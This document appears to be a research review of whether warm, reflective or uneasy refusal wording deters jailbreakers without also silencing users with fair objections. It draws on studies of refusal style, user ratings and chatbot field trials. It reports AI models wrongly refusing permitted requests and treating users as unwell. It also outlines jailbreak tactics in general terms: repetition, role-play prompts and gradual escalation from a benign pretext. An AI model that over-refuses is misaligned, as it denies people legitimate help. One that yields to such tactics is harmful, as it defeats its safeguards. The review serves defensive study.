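# Calming replies as a defense against AI jailbreaks, and their effect on legitimate objections

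## The question and how to measure an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a working computer virus. Many users accept the refusal, but others reword the request, put it in a short story, claim to be a doctor, or send the same words again. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce output that its developers have trained or instructed it to refuse. MLCommons (2026), an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, counts jailbreaks made with a single crafted prompt among the most practical attacks on deployed systems, because they need only the public text box.

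Most defenses against jailbreaks further train the model or filter its inputs and outputs. A calming reply is instead meant to get the user to stop trying, by making them feel heard, thoughtful or slightly ashamed. It is an open question whether people who want forbidden output give up sooner after such a reply, and whether people with good reason to object also stop objecting.

### Four ways to decline

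If a customer halfway through a detective novel asks a bookshop's chatbot who the murderer is, and the chatbot has instructions never to reveal the ending, it could refuse in several ways. A flat refusal, "I can't tell you that," offers no reason, sympathy, question or alternative. A warm refusal adds sympathy or regret: "I can't tell you that, I'm sorry. It's hard to wait when a book has got hold of you." A reflective question invites the customer to think about the request itself: "I can't tell you that. What would you gain by knowing now?" Expressed unease attributes discomfort to the chatbot: "I can't tell you that, and being asked to spoil a book makes me uncomfortable." This section considers how such words affect the reader and leaves open whether the chatbot feels anything.

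Affective de-escalation means wording a refusal to change how the user feels. Its three forms are warmth, reflective questions and expressed unease. A reply can also contain a redirect, which is an offer of another topic or task ("Shall I suggest what to read next?").

The idea that such additions matter has a basis in linguistic theory. Linguists who study politeness call a refusal a face-threatening act because it rejects what the other person expected and blocks what they were trying to do, which threatens the self-image people try to maintain in company. Speakers soften refusals with apologies, reasons and offers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to classify language models' refusals, and two of its distinctions help in comparing tones. The first is between offering an alternative and supplying it. A user who receives a useful substitute may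 stop because they have what they came for, rather than because the reply calmed them. The second is between phrases that directly negate the requested action ("I can't tell you") and phrases that express only reluctance or discomfort. "That makes me uncomfortable", on its own, leaves open whether one more push would work, so all four bookshop replies contain the same "I can't tell you that."

Companies already make choices of this kind. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces a revision of the company's written guidelines for its models, describes the models' default conversational style as warm and empathetic. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues for going further. It found that refusals repeated word for word lead to a dead end where the user "escalates or stops interacting", and it recommends acknowledging the user's point of view instead. But when the user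 is attempting a jailbreak, escalating is a bad result and stopping is a good one, so a reply that keeps the user talking could be worse than one that ends the conversation.

### Attempts, odds and exits

Tone could affect the outcome by changing how many attempts a person makes, how likely each attempt is to succeed, or whether the person leaves for a new conversation or another model.

Some arithmetic shows how the routes interact. The software picks its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds *p*. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

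1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 2%, a person who gets flat refusals tries 20 times, and a softer reply halves that number.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 33.2% |
| 2% | 10 | 18.3% |
| 4% | 10 | 33.5% |

Halving the attempts from twenty to ten lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 33% to 18% if *p* stays at 2%. But if the softer wording also makes the model a little easier to persuade, raising *p* to 4%, ten attempts are about as likely to succeed as twenty were before (last row). The break-even value of *p* is 3.96%. A study that counted only attempts would report that the defense worked in both cases.

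Softer wording might raise *p*, because the model generates its next reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own refusal. There is some indirect evidence for this concern. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models retrained for warmth made more errors and agreed too readily with users. Its refusal counts are much less consistent. On a set of disinformation prompts, one large Llama model refused 67 times before retraining and 12 times after retraining for warmth, but only 6 times after retraining for coldness, while a smaller Mistral model went from 9 refusals to 60 after warmth training. The counts come from a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a kind refusal worded differently. Retraining a whole model is also a much bigger change than adding a sentence of sympathy to one reply. A trial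 therefore has to measure *p* rather than assume which way softer wording would move it.

If the person leaves for another model, the gain can disappear even when *p* stays the same. Suppose they make ten attempts with a 2% chance of success each, give up, and make ten more on a different model where each attempt has a 5% chance. Their chance of at least one success is 51%, compared with 33% if they had stayed and tried 20 times. The first company would see in its records only that the user stopped.

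### Why real attempts are not independent

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show the effect of repetition alone. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also tested this by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each, with no trick or rewording. Their stricter automated judge found no successes when each request was sent once, but over 100 repetitions it found at least one for half of the requests.

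But they caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty, and people produce both. If a refusal mentions a policy on violence, the person leaves the violence out of the next version. Each failure can therefore improve the next attempt, and a reply that explains more may teach the person more about how to rephrase the request. Earlier refusals can also affect how the model responds. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that an earlier refusal left in the conversation makes some models more likely to answer the next request and others less likely.

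The formula also goes wrong when some requests are harder than others. Take two equally common requests, one with a 4% chance of success per attempt and one that never works. The average is 2%, and the formula applied to that average predicts that 98% of people who try 200 times will succeed. The true figure is 50%, because half of them are making the request that never works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting the chance per attempt vary between requests along a curve fitted to the data. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that one attack method, weaker than another on the first attempt, had overtaken it by the fifteenth.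 Similarly, a refusal tone that looks safer after one message may look worse after fifteen, so a comparison has to follow people for longer than a single reply.

The table is best read as a warning about trade-offs. It gives nobody's actual risk.

### Who is still typing

Adversarial persistence means trying again, in the same conversation or a new one, to get output that the model was right to refuse. But models also refuse requests they should answer. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, relays a journalist's explanation that a model is likely to decline any question statistically close to a forbidden one, whatever the user intends. Models can also refuse because they are too cautious about facts. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 declined 57% of the factual questions it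 could have answered. Legitimate pushback means objecting, correcting the model or asking again after a mistaken refusal, or making a justified objection to a wrong answer.

In the bookshop example, one customer is buying the novel for a recently widowed friend and asks whether it contains a suicide. The chatbot treats the question as a request for spoilers and declines. The customer writes, "I'm not asking how it ends, I only need to know whether it will upset her." Another customer, refused the murderer's name, writes, "Pretend you are the murderer and introduce yourself." If we only count follow-up messages, the legitimate objection and the jailbreak attempt score the same, and a tone that silenced both customers would look like a complete success.

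This is a practical difficulty with logs of real conversations, the largest source of evidence. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied how refusals affect users of 15 deployed models by measuring re-engagement, meaning whether the user sent any further message, even an empty one. The measure was meant for companies worried about losing customers, and it suits them, but it cannot show why a person wrote again. Kireyev also had a language model sort the follow-up messages, most of which pressed the refused request again, but the category for retrying and rephrasing includes people the model should have helped in the first place. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because the person may feel calmer, may have given up on a fair question, or may be using a competitor's product instead.

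A calming reply needs selectivity, which is how much more it reduces adversarial persistence than legitimate pushback. A tactic that reduces both by the same proportion has no selectivity, even if the resulting conversations look peaceful.

### What a direct test would need

An experiment has to vary the tone of refusals at random while keeping their content fixed, with the same "I can't", the same reason or lack of one, and the same redirect or lack of one. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of whatever prompted it, since a model may well use its gentlest phrases with its most distressed users. This isn't technically hard. The user study in *Beyond Compliance* (2026) gave its model instructions with a separate slot for tone, filled with "formal", "criticizing" or "inspirational". Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned 599 people to different patterns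 of refusal, using one standard refusal sentence and adding an explanation only in some groups. They asked people how satisfied they were but did not look at whether anyone tried again.

Kireyev points out that an experiment on whether to refuse would require deliberately answering risky requests from one group of users. An experiment on tone avoids this ethical problem because the model refuses everyone. Kireyev's own method, which compares near-identical requests that a model happened to refuse or answer, also avoids the problem, but it cannot separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how the refusal is worded.

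The researchers would then have to follow people beyond the conversation. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two public collections that Kireyev used, contains no user identifiers, so researchers can't tell whether a person gave up or started a new conversation. A company could use accounts to follow people across conversations with its own models. Following them to other companies' models would require another source of data, such as a panel of volunteers who share their chat histories.

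The best existing example of how to measure this comes from research on a different problem, toxic comments online. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and recruited 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments. They assigned some to a control group and the rest to chatbots that used different persuasive approaches, including storytelling, appeals to group norms and encouragement to reflect. Then they tracked everyone's posting for a month. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behavior during the conversation, and some expressed remorse, so the transcripts alone would have made the treatment look promising. But the participants' later toxicity did not differ significantly from the control group's.

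Finally, the trial needs separate outcomes for people whom the model rightly refused and people whom it wrongly refused. Raters would have to sort them using only what came before the reply, because its tone may change everything the user writes afterwards. The trial would record whether people in the first group tried again and how often, and whether any attempt succeeded. For the second group, it would record whether people objected and eventually got their answer. The results also depend on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language, and found a success rate of 96.0% when a program checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply answered the request. In a trial of tone, checking for phrases would bias the results, since it could count an unusually gentle refusal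 as compliance and make warmth look dangerous.

No published trial appears to have done all this with people attempting jailbreaks. Field trials with abusive users, studies of chat logs, and research on crisis negotiation and persuasion each cover only part of it.

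## How models word refusals and how people rate them

Most current chatbots do little to calm users when they refuse. Li and colleagues published the most detailed count in August 2026, analyzing how 16 models replied to 200 harmful prompts. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models ought to refuse, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real conversations that Kireyev also used. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to copyright infringement.

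### What the refusals contained

The researchers based their coding scheme on the theory that a refusal threatens "face", or self-image. Politeness theorists divide face into positive face, the wish to be valued, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. The wording of a refusal affects who gets the blame. "I'm not able to do that" puts the shortcoming on the speaker, "the rules don't allow it" puts the blame on an absent third party, and "that would be wrong" puts it on the person who asked.

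The scheme has three layers. Layer 0 is whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all, judged by what the reply provided, not what it said it would provide. If the model did not comply, layer 1 is the reason it gave, which can be ethics, company policy, inability or nothing. Layer 2 is the wording, including whether the reply directly negates the request and which of 11 optional features come with the refusal, such as apology, hedging, sympathy, criticism of the request and a safer alternative. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and then GPT-5.5 coded all 3,200. On the hand-coded refusals, its labels matched the human ones at least 97% of the time for apology and sympathy, but only 81% of the time for recommending a morally better course of action.

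The models declined 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of those refusals, cited company policy in 6% and inability in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. They rejected the request outright in nine in ten refusals, and no model hedged. About half of the models rarely or never apologized. But in 55% of refusals the models offered to help with something else, and in 39% they supplied a safer alternative immediately.

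These averages hide large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92%. Both companies' models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but their models from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether the decline was a side effect of other training. Newer or larger models do not always apologize less. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, apologized in 61% of its refusals, compared with 14% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

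An opening apology is also a poor guide to the rest of a reply. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they open apologetically but then pass moral judgment. Counting apologies would therefore have overstated how gentle the older models were.

The scheme also has no category for reflective questions, and it counts expressed unease only as one kind of indirect refusal, a group that makes up 10% of the total. So the counts are informative about warmth but provide almost no information about the other two forms of affective de-escalation.

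### Sympathy that implies illness

Sympathy was rare overall, but models expressed it in 23% of their refusals of requests about sex-related crimes, compared with 8% for hate speech. Li and colleagues read the replies and gave a less flattering explanation than an effort to be kind to people making some of the worst requests in the set.

When asked where to stab a person to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologized, declined, and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. When asked for chat rooms that distribute sexual images of children, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and gave the number of a confidential helpline for people attracted to children. Both replies express concern for the user and treat the request as a possible symptom. Li and colleagues argue that this pathologizes the user and carries much the same judgment as open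 criticism. Feeling condemned may provoke the user to contest the refusal.

That is a prediction from politeness theory, and the researchers did not test it. It probably holds for some users and not for others. A person who is frightened by their own urges may be glad of the number. A crime novelist who wants to describe a stabbing accurately has been wrongly refused, and the hint that they are mentally ill gives them a second reason to object. Someone who is testing the model for fun may find the hint funny or take it as a challenge. Li and colleagues' category, "solidarity / empathy", includes both formulaic concern and care that fits the situation, so the 23% cannot be split into helpful and insulting parts.

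Requests about suicide and self-harm drew the most sympathy and the most apologies, but around 40% of the refusals in that category also presented the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude, and people who are suicidal or self-harming often feel ashamed already. Sympathy does not cancel criticism in the same reply, so a trial that adds sympathy to a refusal would need to check whether the refusal also criticizes the request.

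### What people prefer in an experiment

Most researchers who asked people to rate refusals varied what the refusal gave the user, such as a reason or related information, rather than how kind it sounded. The most thorough example is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings of 3,840 query-reply pairs from 480 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays study participants.

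Each participant dealt with eight queries. The wording of a query was always innocent, for instance "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?", and the researchers supplied a motive to go with it. In one version the participant was to imagine being a camper who wants to learn survival skills. In the other, the participant was planning a crime in a remote area and might need to burn the evidence. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five types:

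- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirect, which declined and offered related information;
- partial compliance, which gave general information with no usable detail and never mentioned that anything was missing;
- full compliance.

Half of the replies each person saw were full answers, and the other half consisted of one reply of each remaining type. People rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' published regression coefficients.

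| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Seemed transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Redirect | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Compared with a flat refusal, an explanation or a redirect raised satisfaction by roughly three quarters of a point, and partial compliance raised it by two points. The last column shows that people found partial compliance at least as transparent as a reply that openly declined and said why, even though partial compliance conceals the refusal. People who did not notice that something was withheld could not mark the reply down for it, which is a reason to be cautious about using such ratings as a guide to good design.

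Zheng and colleagues also found that the imagined motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction, but it did change how much the softer replies helped. Partial compliance scored 2.38 points higher on satisfaction than a flat refusal among people with an innocent motive, and 1.70 points higher among people with a harmful one. The redirect's lead over a flat refusal fell by about half, from 0.93 to 0.48, while the explanation's lead barely changed (0.78 and 0.74). Nobody has shown that satisfaction predicts who stops arguing. If it did, partial help and redirects would do more to quiet people with a fair request than people with a bad one, which is the opposite of what a defense against jailbreaks needs.

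Those differences are weak evidence of how real jailbreakers would react. The participants were pretending, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. A participant who imagined burning evidence lost nothing on reading that the chatbot would not discuss campfires, whereas jailbreakers want something specific and many have already put effort into getting it. Participants also could not write back to the chatbot.

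Two earlier studies had similar results for explanations and redirects. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered things a model is technically unable to do, and the other covered things its developers do not permit. People found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

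### When explanations stop helping

In the studies so far, each person saw a given kind of refusal once or a few times. Someone attempting a jailbreak may get ten refusals in a row, and there is some evidence that explanations become less effective with repetition. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 American participants each read 18 factual questions with answers from an AI system. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions. Some groups also saw explanations for the refusals, which cited too little information or conflicting information.

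With two refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. A persistent attacker would get far more than four refusals in 18 questions, so if the pattern extends that far, explaining each refusal would gain very little goodwill from the people the defense is meant for.

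It is uncertain whether this finding extends to jailbreaking. The refusals in this experiment came from a lack of knowledge and carried no moral judgment. Participants had not chosen the questions, and each refusal was to a different question. A jailbreaker is repeatedly refused essentially the same request, and may value a new explanation mainly because it helps them reword the next attempt.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that people mainly wanted an answer. In every group that received refusals, participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated true and false answers together about 1.9 points higher than refusals on the five-point scale, nearly three times the largest gain from an explanation. The gap between false answers alone and refusals was smaller, because people rated true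 answers about 0.75 points higher than false ones.

### Votes on real requests

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena write their own requests, so their motives for asking are their own. They see replies from two models side by side and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them to recognize refusals and the reasons for them, and applied it to the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

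Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, or 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%. Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so the gap between them suggests that people resent moral reasons in particular. Some of the gap may instead come from differences in the requests, because a person who asks for today's gold price may care less about the answer than a person who asks for something risky.

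Among ethical refusals, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the 8% average. An equal increase in how closely the reply matched the subject of the request was associated with a rise of 1.6 points. Longer refusals tend to contain explanations and alternatives, and people tend to favor longer replies in general. Longer refusals may also contain more sympathy, but Pasch did not measure tone or politeness and leaves both for later research.

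The votes suggest that a stock apology was not enough to make people like a refusal. Pasch published in January 2025, so the models in the data are from 2024 or earlier, when leading models apologized in nearly every refusal, according to the count by Li and colleagues. Many of the refusals that lost so heavily must therefore have begun with "I'm sorry". The votes don't show whether a more personal expression of sympathy would have done better.

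People were slightly more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for harmful content. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. The tool left 70% of the refused prompts unflagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these refusals were presumably mistakes, so the low ratings may be due more to the decision to refuse than to the wording. If so, better wording would not address the main cause of the low ratings.

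Refusals can also lead people to switch to another model, where they may still be trying to jailbreak it. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to model how the chance of a refusal affects which model people choose and whether they make risky requests at all.

### More help or more kindness

People might like softer refusals mostly for the extra help they contain and only slightly for their gentle tone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the company's safety policy allows, instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. If a request could serve good or bad ends, the model gives general guidance and leaves out dangerous details. If even that would be unsafe, it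 declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests something else.

During training, an automatic grader scores each reply for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Three possible replies to a request for a dangerous recipe, with invented scores, illustrate the reward. A complete recipe is very helpful (*h* = 0.9) but unsafe (*s* = 0), so it gets a reward of 0. A flat refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1), so it gets 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and proposes a safe substitute might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds of training, the model learns to write the third kind of reply.

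To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers then compared the versions' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers independently judging each comparison. Reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. They judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the old one. GPT-5 had a similar advantage (56% to 32%) over o3, an older OpenAI model, though those two differ in many other ways.

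None of this required extra sympathy. The helpfulness score rewards clear reasons and useful alternatives. On the separate four-point scale the researchers used for automatic evaluation, a flat refusal gets the lowest mark, general safety advice gets a 2, and concrete alternatives get a 3. A refusal that offered only kindness would presumably stay near the bottom. The new replies were also courteous, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect of tone. But it shows that a company can make refusals much better liked by adding useful content. This fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which partial compliance did far better than the other refusals.

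The method has little help to offer when the user is openly malicious. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse courteously and disengage if someone states a clear intention to do harm, such as blowing up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The model can then adjust little except its tone, and the ratings for replies that offered useful alternatives do not apply to these refusals.

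Partial help can also make a jailbreak easier. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which the user starts from a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then nudges the model from general discussion toward quantities and materials. A general overview is a good first reply for that user, who might rate it highly and continue.

A cleaner comparison would keep the refusal fixed and change only the text around it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) comes close on the technical side, with a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes so that it still refuses but gives a more explanatory and constructive reply. However, this also changes the reply's content. None of the rating studies described here compared the same refusal, reason and alternative with and without a sentence of sympathy, and none isolated the effect of a reflective question or expressed unease.

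### Why a liked refusal may not end an attack

Even if warmth alone did raise ratings, it could either discourage or encourage a jailbreaker. A person who feels respected might let the matter drop, or might decide that the chatbot is friendly and worth another try. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people's willingness to use the chatbot again rose from 2.51 with a flat refusal to 4.28 with partial compliance. A company would welcome that from its customers, but it could mean more attempts from a person looking for a way around the rules. Frustration could also have either effect, since some frustrated people quit and others start swearing or rephrasing.

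Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users change their behavior, distrust the model or rephrase the request. But they studied only the models' replies, and say they did not test whether the style of a refusal affects trust, shame or attempts to negotiate the boundary. Chat logs such as those Kireyev studied do record what people typed next. Pasch also had some of these longer conversations, but excluded about 7,500 comparisons that went beyond one message, partly because the later messages might contain jailbreak attempts. That was sensible for a study of satisfaction, but it removed the messages that would have shown whether anyone kept trying after a refusal.

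## Field trials with abusive users of a voice chatbot

From May to August 2020, researchers at Stanford University varied how a voice chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, replied to offensive users and counted how many were offensive again. Nobody had asked these users to be rude, and they could leave at any time. The results, reported in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021), are still the closest evidence on whether the wording of a reply makes people stop. They are dated, however, because Chirpy Cardinal is older than ChatGPT and its replies to offensive users were written in advance by people.

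Chirpy Cardinal was Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon lets university teams test chatbots on the public. Owners of Alexa devices in the United States who said "let's chat" reached one of the competing bots at random. More than 10% of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations contained offensive language. Over half of the offensive remarks were sexual, possibly because Alexa has a female voice by default.

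### Eight scripted replies

The bot first had to recognize offensive remarks. The researchers picked out the 500 most common ones from about a month of conversations and wrote patterns to catch longer remarks that ended in one of them. In a manual check, 91.7% of the remarks this detector flagged were offensive, but it missed more than a third of the offensive ones. The researchers accepted the misses to keep false alarms low. To count later offenses, they used a broader detector that looked for an offensive phrase anywhere in a remark. It missed none in their check, but about one in six of the remarks it flagged was harmless.

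After the first detected offense, the bot chose one strategy and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers mention random selection only among scripts for the same strategy, but the similar group sizes suggest that the bot also chose the strategy at random. It used strategies that included the person's name only with people who had given one.

The main outcome was the re-offense rate, the share of conversations in which a user was offensive again after the bot's reply to a first offense. The researchers also counted how many turns passed before the next offense, and how long the conversation lasted if there was none. They collected 13,276 offensive conversations and compared eight groups that together contained 11,474 of them. Every redirect was a question on a new topic, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?"

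| Reply | Example | Conversations | Re-offense rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Avoidance with name | The same, ending in "Peter" | 867 | 93.8% |
| Question | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Question with name | The same, ending in "Peter" | 836 | 94.7% |
| Avoidance with redirect | Avoidance, then a new topic | 1,759 | 46.6% |
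| Confrontation with redirect | "That is a very suggestive thing to say," then a new topic | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Empathy with redirect | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't," then a new topic | 1,814 | 43.2% |
| Avoidance with name and redirect | Avoidance with "Peter", then a new topic | 860 | 40.6% |

### Redirection without warmth

Adding a redirect to plain avoidance cut the re-offense rate from 91.8% to 46.6%. With avoidance alone, almost everyone who offended again did so in their next remark, and the few users who didn't offend again mostly ended the conversation at once. With a redirect, the next offense came after an average of 7.3 turns, and conversations with no further offense lasted an average of 13.5 more turns.

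The redirect may have worked partly because it gave people something easy to say. A person who says something obscene to a voice chatbot and hears only "I'd rather not talk about that" can repeat it, think of a new subject or leave. A question about musicians is easier to respond to. The redirect could therefore have worked without making anyone calmer or more thoughtful.

The broad detector's false alarms probably do not explain the gap. Redirected conversations lasted much longer, so the detector had more chances to flag a harmless remark in them. If anything, this would make redirects look less effective than they were.

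A redirect changes the subject without addressing the person's feelings, so it is not a form of affective de-escalation. The trial tested empathy only in combination with a redirect, at 43.2%. The fair comparison is with avoidance followed by the same kind of redirect, at 46.6%, rather than with plain avoidance, at 91.8%. That leaves a difference of 3.4 percentage points that empathy could explain, compared with about 45 for the redirect.

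### How much the empathy added

Even the 3.4 points are uncertain, and the published table makes them look firmer than they are. Beside each re-offense rate is a figure in a column headed "CI", for confidence interval. For avoidance with a redirect the figure is ±0.012, which matches one standard error, the typical gap between a rate in a sample and the true rate:

√(0.466 × 0.534 / 1,759) = 0.012

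A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true uncertainty is about twice what the heading suggests. Combining the errors of the two groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 7 points for the benefit of empathy. Li, Soylu and Manning call the difference statistically significant, but say in a footnote that they have not adjusted it for testing several hypotheses and that it needs more data. It would not pass the adjusted threshold they give elsewhere in the paper.

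The size of trial needed to settle the matter follows from a standard formula. Call the two re-offense rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many conversations:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 46.6% and 43.2%, *n* is about 3,350. The Stanford groups were little more than half that size, so the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect this small. A trial of warmth on jailbreakers would also need groups of about 3,350 if the effect and the starting rate were similar, and jailbreakers are harder to find than people who swear at a voice chatbot.

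More data would not show that warmth caused the effect, because the scripts differ in other ways. People may have pressed a little less because "I really can't" sounded more final than "I'd rather not." The team also tailored its empathetic replies to the type of offense, according to *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same bot. Tailoring alone probably did not help much, since the team also tailored the confrontational replies, which did no better than avoidance.

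The empathetic script would also be a risky model for refusing a jailbreak. "If I could talk about it I would" suggests that the bot is on the user's side and that only a rule prevents it from answering. Somebody who wants instructions for a computer virus could take that as a hint to look for a way around the rule. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, count agreeing with harmful remarks as a safety failure in itself, and this script comes close to agreeing. Li, Soylu and Manning similarly worry that a bot with a female voice that redirects the conversation without objecting may teach people that abuse of women goes unnoticed.

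They nevertheless write more confidently in their conclusions than in the footnote. A Stanford AI Lab blog post goes further and advises that a bot should "always empathetically respond" to offenses with a redirect. The trial supports the advice to redirect much better than the advice to show empathy.

Using the person's name along with a redirect produced the lowest rate, 40.6%, but this comparison wasn't properly randomized. Everyone in the group addressed by name had volunteered one, while the other group included people who had withheld theirs and may have been ruder to begin with. Using a name without a redirect did not help.

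### Asking why

After the chatbot asked "Why did you say that?", 95.2% of people offended again, 3.4 points more than after plain avoidance. The researchers had expected the question to make people reflect. The difference is the same size as the apparent benefit of empathy but much more certain (95% interval about 2 to 5 points), because rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample.

The result is still weak evidence on whether reflective questions can work. The bot never combined the question with a redirect, because the designers did not want it to ask two questions in one turn. The 95.2% therefore can't be compared with the rates of about 45% for redirected conversations. The measure is also biased against the question, because a person who honestly explains what they said may repeat the offensive phrase, which the detector would record as a new offense. The researchers read some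 of the answers and concluded that the question invited people to repeat their abuse, but they did not report how many people were explaining themselves and how many were continuing the abuse.

The version of the bot that Paranjape and colleagues describe also ignored people's answers, replying "OK" to whatever reason they gave and then changing the subject. Counselors use reflective questions too, but they respond to the answers.

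The Reddit study by Foote and colleagues, which found no significant change in people's later toxicity, tested language-model chatbots in two waves. In the first, the chatbots mentioned the person's comment that moderators had removed and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" People were hostile in 29% of those conversations and reflected on their behavior in 12%. In the second wave, the chatbots asked what makes online conversations productive, or about something the person had done online and was not proud of. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%.

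A broad question may feel less accusatory than one about a particular offense. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the waves, and they also changed the invitation and the chatbots' tone. About 20% of the people they contacted agreed to take part in the first wave and only 9% in the second, so the second may have attracted people who were more willing to reflect anyway.

### An earlier report that disagrees

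Paranjape and colleagues, including Li, Soylu and Manning, had already published re-offense rates for the same eight strategies in 2020. The two sets of results differ greatly for the four strategies without a redirect.

| Reply | 2020 report | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance with name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Question | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Question with name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
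| Avoidance with redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Confrontation with redirect | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Empathy with redirect | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Avoidance with name and redirect | 34.6% | 40.6% |

In the earlier data, adding a redirect to avoidance without the person's name did not lower the re-offense rate, which was 58.3% with the redirect and 55.4% without it. The question did slightly better than avoidance. Without a redirect, adding the person's name lowered the rate by 16 points for avoidance but raised it by 12 points for the question.

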